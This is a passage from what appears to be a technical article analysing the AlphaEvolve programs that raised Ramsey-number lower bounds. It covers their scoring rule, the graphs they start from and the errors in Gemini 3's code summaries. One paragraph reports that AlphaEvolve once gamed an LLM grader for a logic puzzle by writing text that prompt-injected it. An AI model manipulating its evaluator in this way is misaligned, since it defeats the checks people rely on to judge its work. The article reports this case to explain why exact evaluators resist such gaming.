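The rule for G1 is strict, so a 138-vertex graph with one violation gets −1, the same as a graph with a million. Nagda and colleagues used an equally strict rule in their earlier paper to search for Ramanujan graphs, which are highly connected graphs that resemble random ones. A graph that didn't meet the definition scored minus infinity, and one that did scored the fraction of its edges that run between the two halves of a given division of the vertices. That fraction can rise in small steps, whereas the scores of valid graphs in the Ramsey search differ only by whole vertices, so any finer gradation has to come from G2.

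The bonus is at most one half, so it never outweighs an extra vertex. A program with a valid 101-vertex graph scores higher than one with a valid 100-vertex graph, regardless of their prospects. If two programs have equally large witnesses, G2 breaks the tie.

### How much the bonus distinguishes

To turn violations into a bonus, the evaluator needs a yardstick. Take a graph on v vertices and let a fair coin decide whether to join each pair. Write C(a,b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. A set of r vertices contains C(r,2) pairs, and the chance that the coin joins all of them is 1 in 2^C(r,2). The same reasoning applies to independent sets of size s, so the expected number of violations is

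C(v,r) / 2^C(r,2) + C(v,s) / 2^C(s,2).

The figures below apply this yardstick to R(4,13). They are a fresh calculation and do not come from the Ramsey paper.

If a program returns a valid G1 on 137 vertices and a G2 on 138, G2 has 14,463,090 sets of four vertices. In a random graph of the same size, where each pair of vertices is joined with probability 1/2, about one in 64 of these sets would be a clique, or about 226,000. There are far more sets of 13 vertices, about 5.9 × 10^17, but each contains 78 pairs, and all of them must be unjoined for the set to be independent. The expected number of independent sets of size 13 is about 0.000002, so nearly all the violations in the random graph are cliques of size 4.

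If the bonus falls linearly from 0.5 at zero violations to 0 at 226,000, a prospect with 10 violations earns 0.49998 and one with 1,000 earns 0.4978. Their programs score 274.49998 and 274.4978, a tiny gap, although someone repairing a graph by hand would see a large difference between the two prospects. If either program later finds a valid graph on 138 vertices, its score jumps to at least 552.

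Programs can also get most of the bonus without any search. The fair coin joins too many pairs for R(4,13). Joining each pair with a probability of about 0.34 instead of 0.5 reduces the expected number of violations of both kinds to roughly 27,000 in total, which already gives a bonus of 0.44. The bonus therefore mainly separates programs whose graphs have a sensible number of edges from programs whose graphs don't. It is a much weaker measure of how close a good graph is to being a witness.

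How much this matters depends on how the database chooses parents. If it uses only the order of the scores, a lead of 0.002 has the same effect as a lead of 200, and the doubling and quadrupling change nothing because a larger witness would rank first anyway. If a program's chance of selection grows with the size of its score, a record-breaking program will dominate selection and the bonus will have little effect. The scores can also influence the language model directly, since AlphaEvolve's prompts usually include them.

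A weak bonus matters less because the search programs contain their own scores. For example, the program that AlphaEvolve wrote for R(3,6) uses simulated annealing and counts each triangle 100 times as heavily as an independent set of size 6. The program applies this inner score to every candidate change, and going from 1,000 violations to 10 greatly improves it. AlphaEvolve needs the outer score only to select programs whose inner search works. The scoring also didn't limit the gains to a single vertex, even though going from 138 vertices to 139 adds only four points. The four bounds that the researchers added in April 2026 rose by between three and six.

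### Where the search programs start

The researchers used the same outer loop for every Ramsey number, but it produced different programs for different numbers. The programs fall into roughly four groups, based on the graphs they start from.

Some programs start from random graphs. The program for R(3,5) connects each pair of vertices with probability 0.5, then repairs the graph by simulated annealing. The program for R(4,5) makes up to 15 fresh starts at each graph size and switches between edge probabilities of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45.

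Other programs start from residue graphs. The program for R(4,4) constructs the 17-vertex Paley graph, then searches for an 18-vertex witness, which cannot exist. The program for R(4,13) starts from a 127-vertex residue graph.

A third approach is to search circulant graphs. The program for R(3,9) looks for distance sets in which no two members add up to a third, which rules out triangles from the outset. Several of the record-breaking programs also search circulant graphs, and some search only those.

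The remaining programs keep a pool of different starting graphs. For R(3,11), the pool includes circulant graphs and graphs that the program builds by repeatedly splitting the vertices into groups. The program for R(3,16) uses three algebraic constructions, then extends the largest valid graphs in its pool one vertex at a time.

For the smallest cases, R(3,3) and R(3,4), the language model wrote out the adjacency matrices of known witnesses from memory, without a search. An adjacency matrix is a table of 0s and 1s that records which vertices have an edge between them. Algorithm 1 gives a memorized witness the same score as a discovered one. The lower bound is valid either way, but matching an old record is weaker evidence of a good search method than beating one, because the old graph, or a method for constructing it, may have been in the model's training data.

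### What people supplied

The researchers supplied the outer loop, the scoring rule, the pair (r,s) and the record to beat. AlphaEvolve supplied the search programs, including how each one chooses a starting graph, weighs cliques against independent sets, escapes dead ends and counts violations quickly. Exoo and Tatarevic had to make these decisions themselves. Whether the language model was essential to making them well depends on how other methods perform on the same Ramsey numbers.

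The commercial version of AlphaEvolve has a similar division of labour. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service provides the language models, the program database, the component that builds prompts, and the code that connects them. The document does not list the evaluator among the parts the service provides.

Estimates of how much human work AlphaEvolve requires vary widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the blog post that announced the system, says that most of the mathematical experiments took hours to set up, and Georgiev and colleagues also give a few hours as the average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would steer the system towards valid solutions. Both accounts can be true,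 since a first evaluator is quick to write, but its flaws may take longer to find.

Ramsey numbers avoid some of this trouble because their definition specifies what to check. In the earlier work on the travelling salesman problem, Nagda and colleagues first had to take the existing proof apart and reorganise it so that a program could compute a gadget's quality on its own. A witness graph proves a lower bound without any such step. The human judgement in Algorithm 1 went into the details of the reward, such as the second graph and the multipliers for reaching a record.

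An exact evaluator also makes it harder for programs to score well for the wrong reasons. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, a language model graded answers to a logic puzzle called the Four Guards, and AlphaEvolve succeeded by writing text that manipulated the grader, a technique known as prompt injection. A program that counts cliques and independent sets can't be manipulated this way if its code is correct.

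### Summaries written by Gemini 3

The Ramsey paper briefly summarizes each search program. Gemini 3, a later model from the family that powered AlphaEvolve in 2025, wrote the summaries, and the researchers checked them against the code. This is a sensible way to describe dozens of long machine-written programs, but it is a reason to put less weight on the exact wording.

Some of the names sound grander than the operations they describe. The summary for R(3,11) includes an "Entropic Force Field", which is a pair of weights, one for triangles and one for independent sets of size 11, that change with the current number of each. Exoo and Tatarevic used weights of this kind in 2015.

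A few descriptions are mathematically doubtful. The summary for R(3,10) presents the Paley graph on 29 vertices as a starting point close to what the problem requires, but that graph contains 406 triangles, and a witness for R(3,10) can have none. Each of its vertices also has 14 neighbours, when a witness allows at most 9. The summary for R(3,11) lists a Paley graph on 47 vertices among the starting graphs, but no such graph exists, because 47 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. A program can still produce a graph by checking, in one direction only, whether the difference between each pair of vertices is a square modulo 47, but the result is not a Paley graph.

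Neither slip affects a lower bound, but the summaries are more reliable about which steps a program takes than about why those steps work.

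## The searches that raised R(3,13) and R(3,18)

The programs for R(3,13) and R(3,18) search for triangle-free graphs. The neighbours of any vertex in such a graph form an independent set, so a vertex has at most 12 neighbours in a witness for R(3,13) and at most 17 in a witness for R(3,18).

There is also a less strict lower limit on how many neighbours a vertex can have. If a vertex v has d neighbours in a 60-vertex witness for R(3,13), deleting v and its neighbours leaves 59 − d vertices. These cannot contain an independent set of size 12, because v has no edge to any of them and would enlarge it to 13. The remaining graph is therefore a witness for R(3,12). The largest known witness for R(3,12) has 52 vertices, so if v had six neighbours or fewer, the remaining graph would set a new record. The same argument applies to the 99-vertex witness for R(3,18), where deleting a vertex with six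 neighbours or fewer, along with those neighbours, would leave at least 92 vertices, one more than the largest known witness for R(3,17).

So unless one of the new graphs contains a smaller graph that would set another record, every vertex has between 7 and 12 neighbours in the first and between 7 and 17 in the second. Such graphs are sparse. Goedgebeur and Radziszowski cite a general result that a triangle-free graph on n vertices with no independent set of size k+1 has at least 6n − 13k edges. The 60-vertex graph therefore has at least 204 edges, and the limit on neighbours allows at most 360, out of 1,770 pairs of vertices. The 99-vertex graph has between 373 and 841 edges, out of 4,851 pairs.

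### Adding a vertex without making a triangle

To extend a witness for R(3,13) by one vertex, a program has to choose an independent set N as the new vertex's neighbours, and N has to contain at least one vertex from every existing independent set of size 12.

The 8-vertex witness for R(3,4) with distance set {1, 4} illustrates both conditions. Deleting vertex 0 leaves vertices 1 to 7 and nine edges: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 6–7, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. This graph has five independent sets of size 3: {1,3,6}, {1,4,6}, {1,4,7}, {2,4,7} and {2,5,7}. A new vertex must have a neighbour in each of them.

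| Neighbours of the new vertex | Independent? | Sets of size 3 it misses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | No | None | A triangle |
| {1,3,6} | Yes | {2,4,7} and {2,5,7} | Two independent sets of size 4 |
| {1,7} | Yes | None | A witness with 11 edges |
| {1,4,7} | Yes | None | The original witness, with 12 edges |

Only N = {1,4,7} satisfies both conditions. The last two rows also show that adding neighbours cannot break either condition as long as N stays independent, because an extra edge never creates an independent set. A search therefore needs to check only maximal independent sets, those that no other vertex can join. The 7-vertex graph has six of them.

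Goedgebeur and Radziszowski apply the same idea to whole graphs. Of the 477,142 largest witnesses for R(3,8), only 21,798 are maximal, meaning that any new edge would create a triangle. Deleting edges from these maximal graphs produces all the others.

### Sum-free sets

One can rule out triangles in a circulant graph before building it by choosing a distance set that is sum-free, meaning that no two members, equal or not, add up to a member. Going a steps round the circle and then b more ends a + b steps from the start, so a triangle appears whenever a, b and a + b are all in the distance set.

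To avoid triangles, a distance set on a circle of n vertices must be sum-free and must also have no three members, repeats allowed, that add up to n. For example, {3, 4} is sum-free, since 6, 7 and 8 are not in it. But on a circle of 10 vertices, 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, so the vertices 0, 3 and 6 form a triangle.

A useful sum-free set has to be small, because each distance normally gives a vertex two neighbours, and a vertex in a witness for R(3,13) can have at most 12. Large sum-free sets are easy to find but don't work here. For example, on an even number of vertices, the odd distances form a sum-free set, so the resulting graph has no triangles, but the even-numbered vertices form an independent set containing half the graph.

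That limit makes the circulant search much easier. On 57 vertices there are 28 possible distances and about 268 million distance sets, but fewer than 500,000 of these contain at most six distances. On 97 vertices, a witness for R(3,18) can use at most eight of the 48 distances, which reduces the number of sets from 281 trillion to 465 million.

### How far circulant graphs can go

When AlphaEvolve's programs ran, nobody had published the exact size of the largest circulant witness for either number. Coniglio, Furini and colleagues did so in August 2026, in *An Integer Programming Approach to Compute Lower Bounds for Ramsey Numbers*. They define the circulant Ramsey number as one more than the number of vertices in the largest circulant witness. It is 58 for (3,13) and 98 for (3,18), so the largest circulant witnesses have 57 and 97 vertices.

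To prove this, they had to exclude every larger size up to the known upper bound on the Ramsey number, because there can be no circulant witness at one size but one at a larger size. For (3,13) they excluded 58 to 67 vertices, which took about 24 seconds of computing time in total. These exclusions depend on the solver being correct, but the limit on neighbours leaves fewer than 1.4 million distance sets even at 67 vertices, so a simple program could recheck them one by one. For (3,18) they had to exclude 22 sizes, from 98 to 119.

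Circulant graphs alone could therefore not have matched the old records of 60 for R(3,13) and 99 for R(3,18), let alone raised them to 61 and 100. The best bounds they can give are 58, which Kalbfleisch published in 1966, and 98, which dates from 1994.

The table compares these limits with the records in the April 2026 revision of Radziszowski's survey and the bounds that Nagda and colleagues listed in March. A dash means they listed no bound.

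| Ramsey number | Best bound from circulant graphs | Record, April 2026 | AlphaEvolve, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(3,12) | 49 | 53 | – |
| R(3,13) | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| R(3,14) | 64 | 67 | – |
| R(3,15) | 73 | 74 | – |
| R(3,16) | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| R(3,17) | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| R(3,18) | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| R(3,19) | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| R(3,20) | 111 | 111 | 111 |

For R(3,17), R(3,19) and R(3,20), a good search of circulant graphs is enough to match the record. The other six records need a less symmetric graph, and AlphaEvolve reached three of them. It beat one of Kolodyazhny's four records. The other three, marked by dashes, have no match in the March list.

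### The R(3,13) program

The program for R(3,13) first tries circulant graphs with random distance sets and keeps the largest witness it finds. A circulant witness can have at most 57 vertices, so the program must then add at least three to reach 60.

According to the summary that Gemini 3 wrote of the code, each new vertex goes through these steps:

1. The program builds several candidate neighbourhoods. One method picks vertices so as to meet the existing independent sets of size 12, another uses a maximum independent set, and a third picks at random.
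2. It runs a short round of simulated annealing on each candidate, with faster cooling than usual.
3. It keeps the candidate with the lowest score and discards the others.
4. It runs full annealing on that graph, to remove the remaining triangles and independent sets of size 13.

The first two methods in step 1 each target one of the two conditions on N. A set built to meet every independent set of size 12 may contain edges, which would create triangles. A maximum independent set creates no triangles but may miss some of the sets it should meet. Either method can therefore give a starting set that satisfies only one condition, and the annealing has to satisfy the other.

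The trial runs in step 2 are a sensible precaution, because Exoo and Tatarevic had found that the graph with the fewest violations isn't always the easiest to repair. A short run tests directly how well repair works on a candidate. The trials add little computing time, since the program reserves the long run for one candidate.

In step 4 the score is

E(G) = λ₃ · (number of triangles) + λ₁₃ · (number of independent sets of size 13),

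where λ₃ and λ₁₃ are weights. If triangles are the commoner violation, the program raises λ₃. Suppose a change would remove one triangle but create two independent sets of size 13. With equal weights of 1, it raises the score by 1, and the annealing will often reject it. With λ₃ at 3, the same change lowers the score by 1, and the program accepts it. The balance between the two kinds of violation can therefore shift during a run without anyone choosing a fixed ratio in advance, much as in Exoo and Tatarevic's search.

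The summary describes the program as optimising the new vertex's connections, but also as refining the whole graph, so it is unclear which edges the annealing can change. If it can change only edges at the new vertex, the final witness must contain the starting circulant graph intact, with a few vertices attached. If it can change any edge, the final witness may keep little of the original symmetry. Allowing any edge to change would make the search stronger, because a witness that has no valid N can still lead to a larger one once other edges change.

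The formula printed for the first method in step 1 is also looser than the condition it stands for. It reads

N(v_new) ← {u ∈ V | u intersects C ∈ C₁₂(G_curr)},

where C₁₂(G_curr) is the collection of independent sets of size 12 in the current graph. Read literally, this makes the new vertex a neighbour of every vertex that belongs to any of those sets. The actual condition asks for at least one vertex from each set, as the sentence before the formula correctly states.

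The difference is large. In the 7-vertex example, every vertex belongs to some independent set of size 3, so the analogous formula would make all seven vertices neighbours of the new one. Each of the nine edges would then form a triangle with the new vertex. A 57-vertex circulant witness has the same problem. It must contain an independent set of size 12, because otherwise it would be a circulant witness for R(3,12), and those have at most 48 vertices. Rotations of that set cover every vertex, so the formula would give the new vertex 57 neighbours when it can have at most 12. The most likely explanation is a slip in the summary, which doesn't affect the bound because the bound rests on the finished graph.

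### The R(3,18) program

Two of the R(3,18) program's three strategies are designed to avoid creating triangles, whereas the R(3,13) program lets them appear and then removes them. The summary of the R(3,18) program doesn't mention annealing. The program starts at 60 vertices, or at one more than its best graph so far has if that is larger, and tries all three strategies at each size before moving up.

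The first strategy generates a maximal sum-free distance set, one to which no distance can be added without breaking sum-freeness, and builds a graph from it. The printed formula is also slightly off here. It allows only distances up to n/2 and tests the plain difference between two vertex numbers, so 0 and n − 1 would not be neighbours even when 1 is in the set. That would place the vertices on a line, where ordinary sum-freeness is enough to exclude all triangles. The strategy's name, "Cyclic Construction", suggests that the program measures distances round a circle, in which case it cannot produce a witness on more than 97 vertices.

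The second strategy divides the vertices into blocks of equal size and uses one sum-free set for edges within a block and another for edges between blocks. For three blocks of 33 vertices, this leaves 16 yes-or-no choices for each set, or 32 in total, compared with 49 for a circulant graph on 99 vertices. This family is narrower than Exoo and Tatarevic's block-circulant graphs, which can use different distances for different pairs of blocks, but it includes graphs that are not circulant.

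However, two sum-free sets do not guarantee a triangle-free graph, because the sets must also be compatible with each other. For example, two blocks, A and B, could each be a circle of five vertices, with distance set {1} within a block and {2} between blocks. Both sets are sum-free, but vertices 2 and 3 of block A are neighbours and both are at distance 2 from vertex 0 of block B, so the three form a triangle. According to the summary, the first and third strategies guarantee triangle-free graphs, but it does not say the same of this one. AlphaEvolve's evaluator would still reject any witness that contained a triangle.

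The third strategy adds one vertex to the best valid graph. It goes through the existing vertices and makes each one a neighbour of the new vertex unless that would complete a triangle. The resulting neighbourhood N is always a maximal independent set, so the first condition holds. The procedure doesn't guarantee the second condition, which depends on the order in which the program considers the vertices.

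On the 7-vertex graph, the greedy rule's result depends on the order in which the program considers the vertices. If it considers them in numerical order, it rejects 2, 4, 5 and 7 and ends with {1,3,6}, which fails. If it considers 1 and 7 first, it can then add only 4 and ends with {1,4,7}, which works.

None of these strategies controls the independent sets directly, so the program has to check each candidate graph for an independent set of size 18. A quick heuristic looks for one first, and if it succeeds, the program can discard the graph. The heuristic can miss such a set, so if it finds none, an exact solver computes the size of the largest independent set. The program accepts the graph only if that size is 17 or less.

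The survey *Some recent results in Ramsey theory* (2026) describes the simplest heuristic of this kind, which picks any vertex, deletes it and its neighbours, and repeats. On 99 vertices with at most 17 neighbours each, every pick removes at most 18 vertices, so the method is certain to find an independent set of size 6. It will usually find a larger one, but the second stage is necessary because 6 is far below 18. The exact computation is slow in general, although Nagda and colleagues report that counting cliques and independent sets was not the limiting factor for graphs of the sizes they studied.

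If the first strategy works on a circle, the 99-vertex witness must have come from blocks or from greedy growth, but the summary does not record which. Growth from the largest circulant witness would have required adding two vertices, and the first would already have tied Exoo's 2006 record. Either way, a program with no repair step beat a bound that had stood for twenty years, which fits Radziszowski's remark that some records in this part of his tables should not be hard to improve.

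The approach that worked for R(3,18) is not a general method for triangle-free graphs, though. Nagda and colleagues found that search programs that succeeded on one Ramsey number did not seem to succeed on others, even when the programs ran for a reasonably long time.

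## The searches that raised R(4,13), R(4,14) and R(4,15)

A witness for R(4,s) may contain triangles, so these searches don't need the methods that the R(3,s) searches used to avoid them. The graphs are also larger, with 138 to 158 vertices. AlphaEvolve's programs for R(4,13), R(4,14) and R(4,15) share very little. The first repairs a known graph edge by edge, the second tests highly symmetric graphs without repairing them, and the third switches between small changes and very large ones. This description of the code again relies on Gemini 3's summaries.

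### R(4,13): enlarging the 127-vertex graph

The program for R(4,13) starts from the 127-vertex cubic residue graph. This graph has no clique of size 4 and no independent set of size 12, and therefore none of size 13. It is thus already a witness for R(4,13), although the description in the summary is only "likely very close to valid". A new record needs eleven more vertices.

Deleting one edge from this graph cannot create an independent set of size 13, but adding one always creates cliques of size 4. An independent set of size 13 created by a deletion would contain both ends of the deleted edge, so dropping one end would leave an independent set of size 12 in the original graph, which has none. Two vertices without an edge between them have either 14 or 16 common neighbours, depending on their distance, and joining them turns every edge among those neighbours into part of a new clique of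 size 4. A direct count gives 22 new cliques for a pair at distance 9 and 33 for a pair at distance 3. The graph's symmetry maps every other unjoined pair onto one of these two cases.

To add a vertex, the program copies the connections of an existing one and then flips 5 to 15% of them, removing some edges and adding others. Copying suits this seed graph well. If v′ is an exact copy of v and no edge joins them, a clique can contain only one of the two. Replacing v′ with v would then give a clique of the same size in the seed graph, which has none of size 4, so the copy creates none either. The copy can add one vertex to an independent set that contains v, but the seed graph's independent sets have at most 11 vertices, and a graph for R(4,13) may have independent sets of 12.

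The first three copies need no search if the originals form a triangle, such as 0, 1 and 2. An independent set contains at most one vertex of a triangle, so it gains at most one vertex from the copies. This gives a witness on 130 vertices. The general inequality behind the old record for R(4,18) gives 132 vertices, the record before 2015. The last six vertices are the hard ones to add.

The random flips reduce this advantage. If the percentage applies to all 127 possible connections of the new vertex, the program flips between 6 and 19 of them, and about two thirds of the flips add an edge. Each added edge alone creates 22 or 33 cliques, so a perturbed copy of a vertex in the seed graph usually begins with dozens of violations. The flips make more sense later, when an exact copy would create independent sets of size 13 and the new vertex has to differ from the original.

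### Choosing which edge to flip

A graph on 138 vertices has 9,453 pairs to flip, and computing the exact effect of a flip can be slow. For an added edge, the program must count the edges among the common neighbours of its two ends. For a removed edge, it must count the independent sets of size 11 among the vertices joined to neither end, which takes far longer.

The program therefore ranks candidate flips by a quick estimate first. It uses the number of common neighbours to estimate the risk of new cliques, and the number of common non-neighbours for the risk of new independent sets. It then computes the exact effect of only the top-ranked flips.

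In the seed graph, the estimate ranks the two kinds of missing edge correctly, since adding an edge creates 22 cliques if its endpoints have 14 common neighbours and 33 if they have 16. But the estimate can also be misleading. Vertices 0 and 1 have eleven common neighbours, no two of which are adjacent. If the edge between 0 and 1 were missing, restoring it would create no cliques, but the estimate would still penalise it for the eleven common neighbours. The exact calculation corrects errors like this, but only for flips that survive the first ranking.

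The program also keeps a list of every clique of size 4 and every independent set of size 13 in the current graph. After each flip, it updates only the entries that the flip affects. A list is more useful than a total count because it shows where the violations are. If two remaining cliques share vertices a and b, removing the edge between a and b destroys both cliques.

The summary is only partly fair in contrasting these lists with earlier approaches that just counted violations, because the annealing method of Exoo and Tatarevic already kept a list of the pairs involved in violations. It typically refreshed that list only after a number of steps equal to a quarter of the number of pairs, or about 2,360 steps on 138 vertices. AlphaEvolve's program stores the violations themselves and keeps them current.

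The program uses tabu search to choose which edges to flip. After 500 steps without an improvement, it makes a short series of random flips regardless of their effect (a "Strategic Kick" in the summary) and continues from there. The summary doesn't include weights for the two kinds of violation, so it is unclear whether the program counts them equally.

### The same seed graph in 2015 and 2026

In 2015, Exoo and Tatarevic started from the same residue graph and reached 137 vertices. They laid copies of the graph's adjacency matrix side by side as blocks. If every block is the same, a vertex in the second copy has the same neighbours as its counterpart in the first, so the starting graph on 137 vertices is the residue graph plus exact copies of ten of its vertices. AlphaEvolve's program also duplicates vertices, but it does so one at a time, with noise, and repairs the graph in between.

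| | Exoo and Tatarevic | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Starting graph | Copies of the residue graph, cut to the target size | The residue graph itself |
| Growth | None, since the size is fixed from the start | One perturbed copy of a vertex at a time |
| Choosing a change | Exact score of every permitted change, or annealing on edges and non-edges in violations | Cheap ranking, then exact effect of the best candidates |
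| Dead ends | Changing weights, and occasional restarts | Random flips after 500 steps without progress |
| Result | 137 vertices | 138 vertices |

Exoo and Tatarevic had already grown a graph in stages in their search for R(4,11). They began with 60 vertices in four circles of 15 and added one circle at a time, reaching 75, 90 and then 105 vertices. At each stage they allowed larger independent sets. The 105-vertex graph was nearly a witness for R(4,11), but they could not repair it while keeping the circles intact. They removed four vertices, changed edges one at a time for about a week of processor time, and ended with a witness on 101 vertices.

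The quick ranking seems the most likely of the differences in the table to have mattered. Local search on graphs made from the 127-vertex graph was particularly slow in 2015, and a method that scores every permitted change exactly repeats the full calculation thousands of times per step. A shortlist avoids most of that work. Still, one extra vertex is weak evidence that the newer moves are better. Exoo and Tatarevic expected that their method could go further with enough computing time, and eleven years of faster processors would also have helped it.

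### R(4,14): distance sets made of orbits

The program for R(4,14) searches only circulant graphs whose distance set is a union of orbits. An orbit is the set of distances reached from a starting distance by repeatedly multiplying by a fixed number g, modulo the number of vertices. The program does not use any part of the 127-vertex graph.

A circle of 13 vertices has six possible distances. Take g = 5:

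1. Start with 1. Multiplying by 5 gives 5, and again gives 25, which is 12 modulo 13. On a circle of 13, a step of 12 is the same as a step of 1 the other way, so the orbit closes and contains the distances 1 and 5.
2. Start with 2. Multiplying by 5 gives 10, which is distance 3, and 3 × 5 = 15 leads back to 2. The orbit is {2, 3}.
3. Start with 4. Multiplying by 5 gives 20, or 7 modulo 13, which is distance 6, and 6 × 5 = 30 leads back to 4. The orbit is {4, 6}.

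A union includes or excludes each of the three orbits as a whole, so there are 2^3 = 8 unions instead of 2^6 = 64 distance sets. For R(3,5), whose largest witnesses have 13 vertices, exactly three of the 64 distance sets give a witness. These are the three orbits, so the restriction misses none of them. On 17 vertices, doubling splits the distances into {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}, which are the two colours in the example that Coniglio and colleagues give for R(4,4).

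What the restriction adds is a second kind of symmetry besides rotation. If the distance set is a union of orbits, multiplying every vertex number by g also maps the graph onto itself, provided g shares no factor with the number of vertices. The cubic residue graph has this symmetry. On 127 vertices, doubling splits the 63 distances into nine orbits of seven, and the residue graph consists of three of them:

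- {1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 63}
- {5, 10, 20, 33, 40, 47, 61}
- {19, 25, 27, 38, 50, 51, 54}

A search through all unions of doubling orbits would therefore find this graph in at most 2^9 = 512 tests, without using cubes. There are 2^63 distance sets in total, too many to test one by one.

### The search on 147 vertices

A circulant graph on 147 vertices has 73 possible distances. The number of orbits they form depends on the multiplier, and there is a wide choice because 147 = 3 × 7 × 7. The table gives one multiplier for each way of dividing the distances.

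| Multiplier | Orbits | Unions to test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 32 |
| 4 | 7 | 128 |
| 71 | 13 | 8,192 |
| 116 | 17 | 131,072 |
| 22 | 19 | 524,288 |
| 67 | 25 | 33.6 million |
| 50 | 49 | 563 trillion |
| None | 73 | 9.4 × 10^21 |

If there are at most 14 orbits, the program tests every union of them, at most 16,384 graphs. On 147 vertices, this covers the first three rows. With more orbits, it samples unions at random and keeps only those in which each vertex has between 24 and 48 neighbours.

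This window is narrower than the problem requires. In a witness for R(4,14), the neighbours of any vertex form a witness for R(3,14), and the non-neighbours form a witness for R(4,13). The largest known witnesses for these have 66 and 138 vertices, so each vertex can have from 8 to 66 neighbours unless the new graph contains another record-breaking graph. The window reflects a guess about where witnesses are common. With multiplier 67, only about 1.8 million of the 33.6 million unions fall inside it, few enough for a program to test them all instead of sampling.

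The test is a yes-or-no filter at vertex 0, as in earlier circulant searches. For speed, the program stores each vertex's connections as a string of binary digits, one per vertex. A single operation on two of these strings finds all the common neighbours of their vertices, and the program repeats this operation at each step of its search for a triangle or an independent set. According to the summary, the program can evaluate thousands of combinations per second.

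The program uses no cost function beyond this filter, and the summary describes no repair step. The program doesn't need a way to escape dead ends, because a failed union doesn't affect the next one. It also can't extend a circulant graph by adding a vertex, because that breaks its rotational symmetry, so it has to search each size separately. A circulant witness can exist at one size even if none exists at the size below, so a failure on 146 vertices would not have been a reason to give up on 147.

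If the summary describes the program correctly, the 147-vertex witness must be circulant and can be specified by 12 to 24 distances. It would then be very different from the 146-vertex graph behind the old record, which Exoo and Tatarevic built by enlarging the 127-vertex graph and repairing it. That method normally leaves little symmetry. Their circulant searches changed one distance at a time, which on 147 vertices means 73 separate choices. The orbit program has far fewer choices, and each changes several distances.

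A search limited to unions of orbits misses many circulant witnesses. For example, it could not have found Yu's later 251-vertex graph for R(4,20). Because 251 is prime, every multiplier that combines any of the 125 possible distances produces orbits of 5, 25 or 125 distances. Yu's distance set has 32 members, which is not a multiple of 5, so it cannot be a union of such orbits. Yu instead used orbits as a source of candidates. Multiplication by fifth powers splits the 125 distances into five orbits of 25, and Yu's search picked distances one by one from the 50 in two of these orbits.

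### R(4,15): a memory of earlier graphs

For R(4,15), the program starts on a new size either by building a residue graph on a prime number of vertices near the target or by extending its best graph so far.

The type of residue graph makes a large difference. The summary mentions both Paley graphs, which use squares, and a generalised version. The prime just below the target of 158 is 157, and the Paley graph on 157 vertices contains 346,970 cliques of size 4, not many fewer than the roughly 381,000 in a typical graph built by coin flips. Each of its vertices also has 78 neighbours, more than the 73 vertices of the largest known witness for R(3,15). The final graph must have no cliques of size 4, and using cubes instead of squares gives a much better starting point, with 10,205 of these cliques and 52 neighbours per vertex.

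When the program adds a vertex to its best graph, it uses a memory to help choose the vertex's connections. One part of the memory counts how often each pair of vertices had an edge in earlier valid graphs, and the other counts how often each distance occurred.

Both counts have limits. The count for a pair depends on how the program numbers the vertices, so it is informative only if successive graphs keep the same numbering, as they do when each graph extends the last. The count for a distance goes up by one if a valid graph has at least one edge at that distance. This separates good distances from bad ones in circulant graphs, which contain either every edge at a given distance or none. But a less regular graph with several thousand edges will have an edge at nearly every distance, so its counts barely distinguish one distance from another.

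The program removes all cliques of size 4 before it turns to independent sets. During this first phase it combines tabu search with simulated annealing, and it cools more slowly as the number of cliques approaches zero. When it removes an edge from a clique, it ranks the candidates by

Score(e) = ΔK₄ − λ₁ · Risk − λ₂ · M(e).

The formula makes sense if ΔK₄ is the number of cliques that removing edge e would destroy, and if the program removes the edge with the highest score. Risk estimates the danger of creating large independent sets, M(e) is the memory's count of earlier valid graphs containing e, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Suppose removing one edge would destroy three cliques, but that edge occurred in four earlier valid graphs, while removing another would destroy two cliques, and that edge occurred in none. If both carry the same risk and λ₂ is 0.5, the first scores 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 and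 the second scores 2, before the deduction for risk, so the program removes the second edge.

The risk term is essential because a program that minimized only cliques could eliminate them by deleting every edge, which would turn the whole graph into one independent set.

Once no cliques of size 4 remain, the program samples the graph for an independent set of size 15. It then adds an edge between whichever of the set's 105 pairs of vertices creates the fewest new cliques. Exoo and Tatarevic only gave the small cliques more weight, which for R(4,15) would be between 3.75 and about 14 times the weight of an independent set. With such weights, the search can still accept one clique to avoid a large number of independent sets. AlphaEvolve's program removes cliques first, however many independent sets that leaves.

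### Flipping a whole distance

If the search stalls while cliques remain, the program finds the most common distance between their vertices and flips every pair of vertices at that distance. On 158 vertices this changes 158 pairs at once, or 79 if the distance is half the circle.

The effect of the flip depends on the graph's symmetry. In a circulant graph, the flip removes the distance from the distance set, which is the usual single move in a circulant search. This destroys every clique that uses the distance, though it may create independent sets. In a graph that has lost its symmetry, some pairs at that distance have no edge, and flipping them adds edges that can complete new cliques. The program escapes its dead end in both cases, but the move is a systematic repair only when the graph is circulant.

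The text describes the distances as cyclic, but the printed formulas use |u − v| for the distance between u and v, even when the other way round the circle is shorter. Under these formulas, vertices 0 and 157 would be 157 apart instead of 1, and the flip would not keep a circulant graph circulant. The summary for R(3,18) has a similar slip.

This summary has the most inventive vocabulary of the three, and some of the names suggest mathematics that the steps don't contain.

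| Label | What the program does | Is the name mathematically apt? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic memory | Counts edges and distances in earlier valid graphs | No. It is a frequency table, unrelated to harmonic analysis |
| Spectral initialization | Builds a residue graph or extends the best graph | No. In graph theory "spectral" refers to the eigenvalues of a matrix, and the summary mentions none |
| Orbit | Treats all pairs at one distance as a group | Yes, if distances run round the circle, because rotation then carries each pair to all the others |
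| Harmonic tunneling | Flips every pair at one distance | The move is standard in circulant searches, but the name is only a metaphor from physics |
| Constraint toggle | Removes cliques first, then independent sets | It is a fair plain description |

In this program, the mathematical term "orbit" means a set of pairs of vertices linked by rotation, whereas in the program for R(4,14) it means a set of distances linked by multiplication.

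### Why the programs did not transfer

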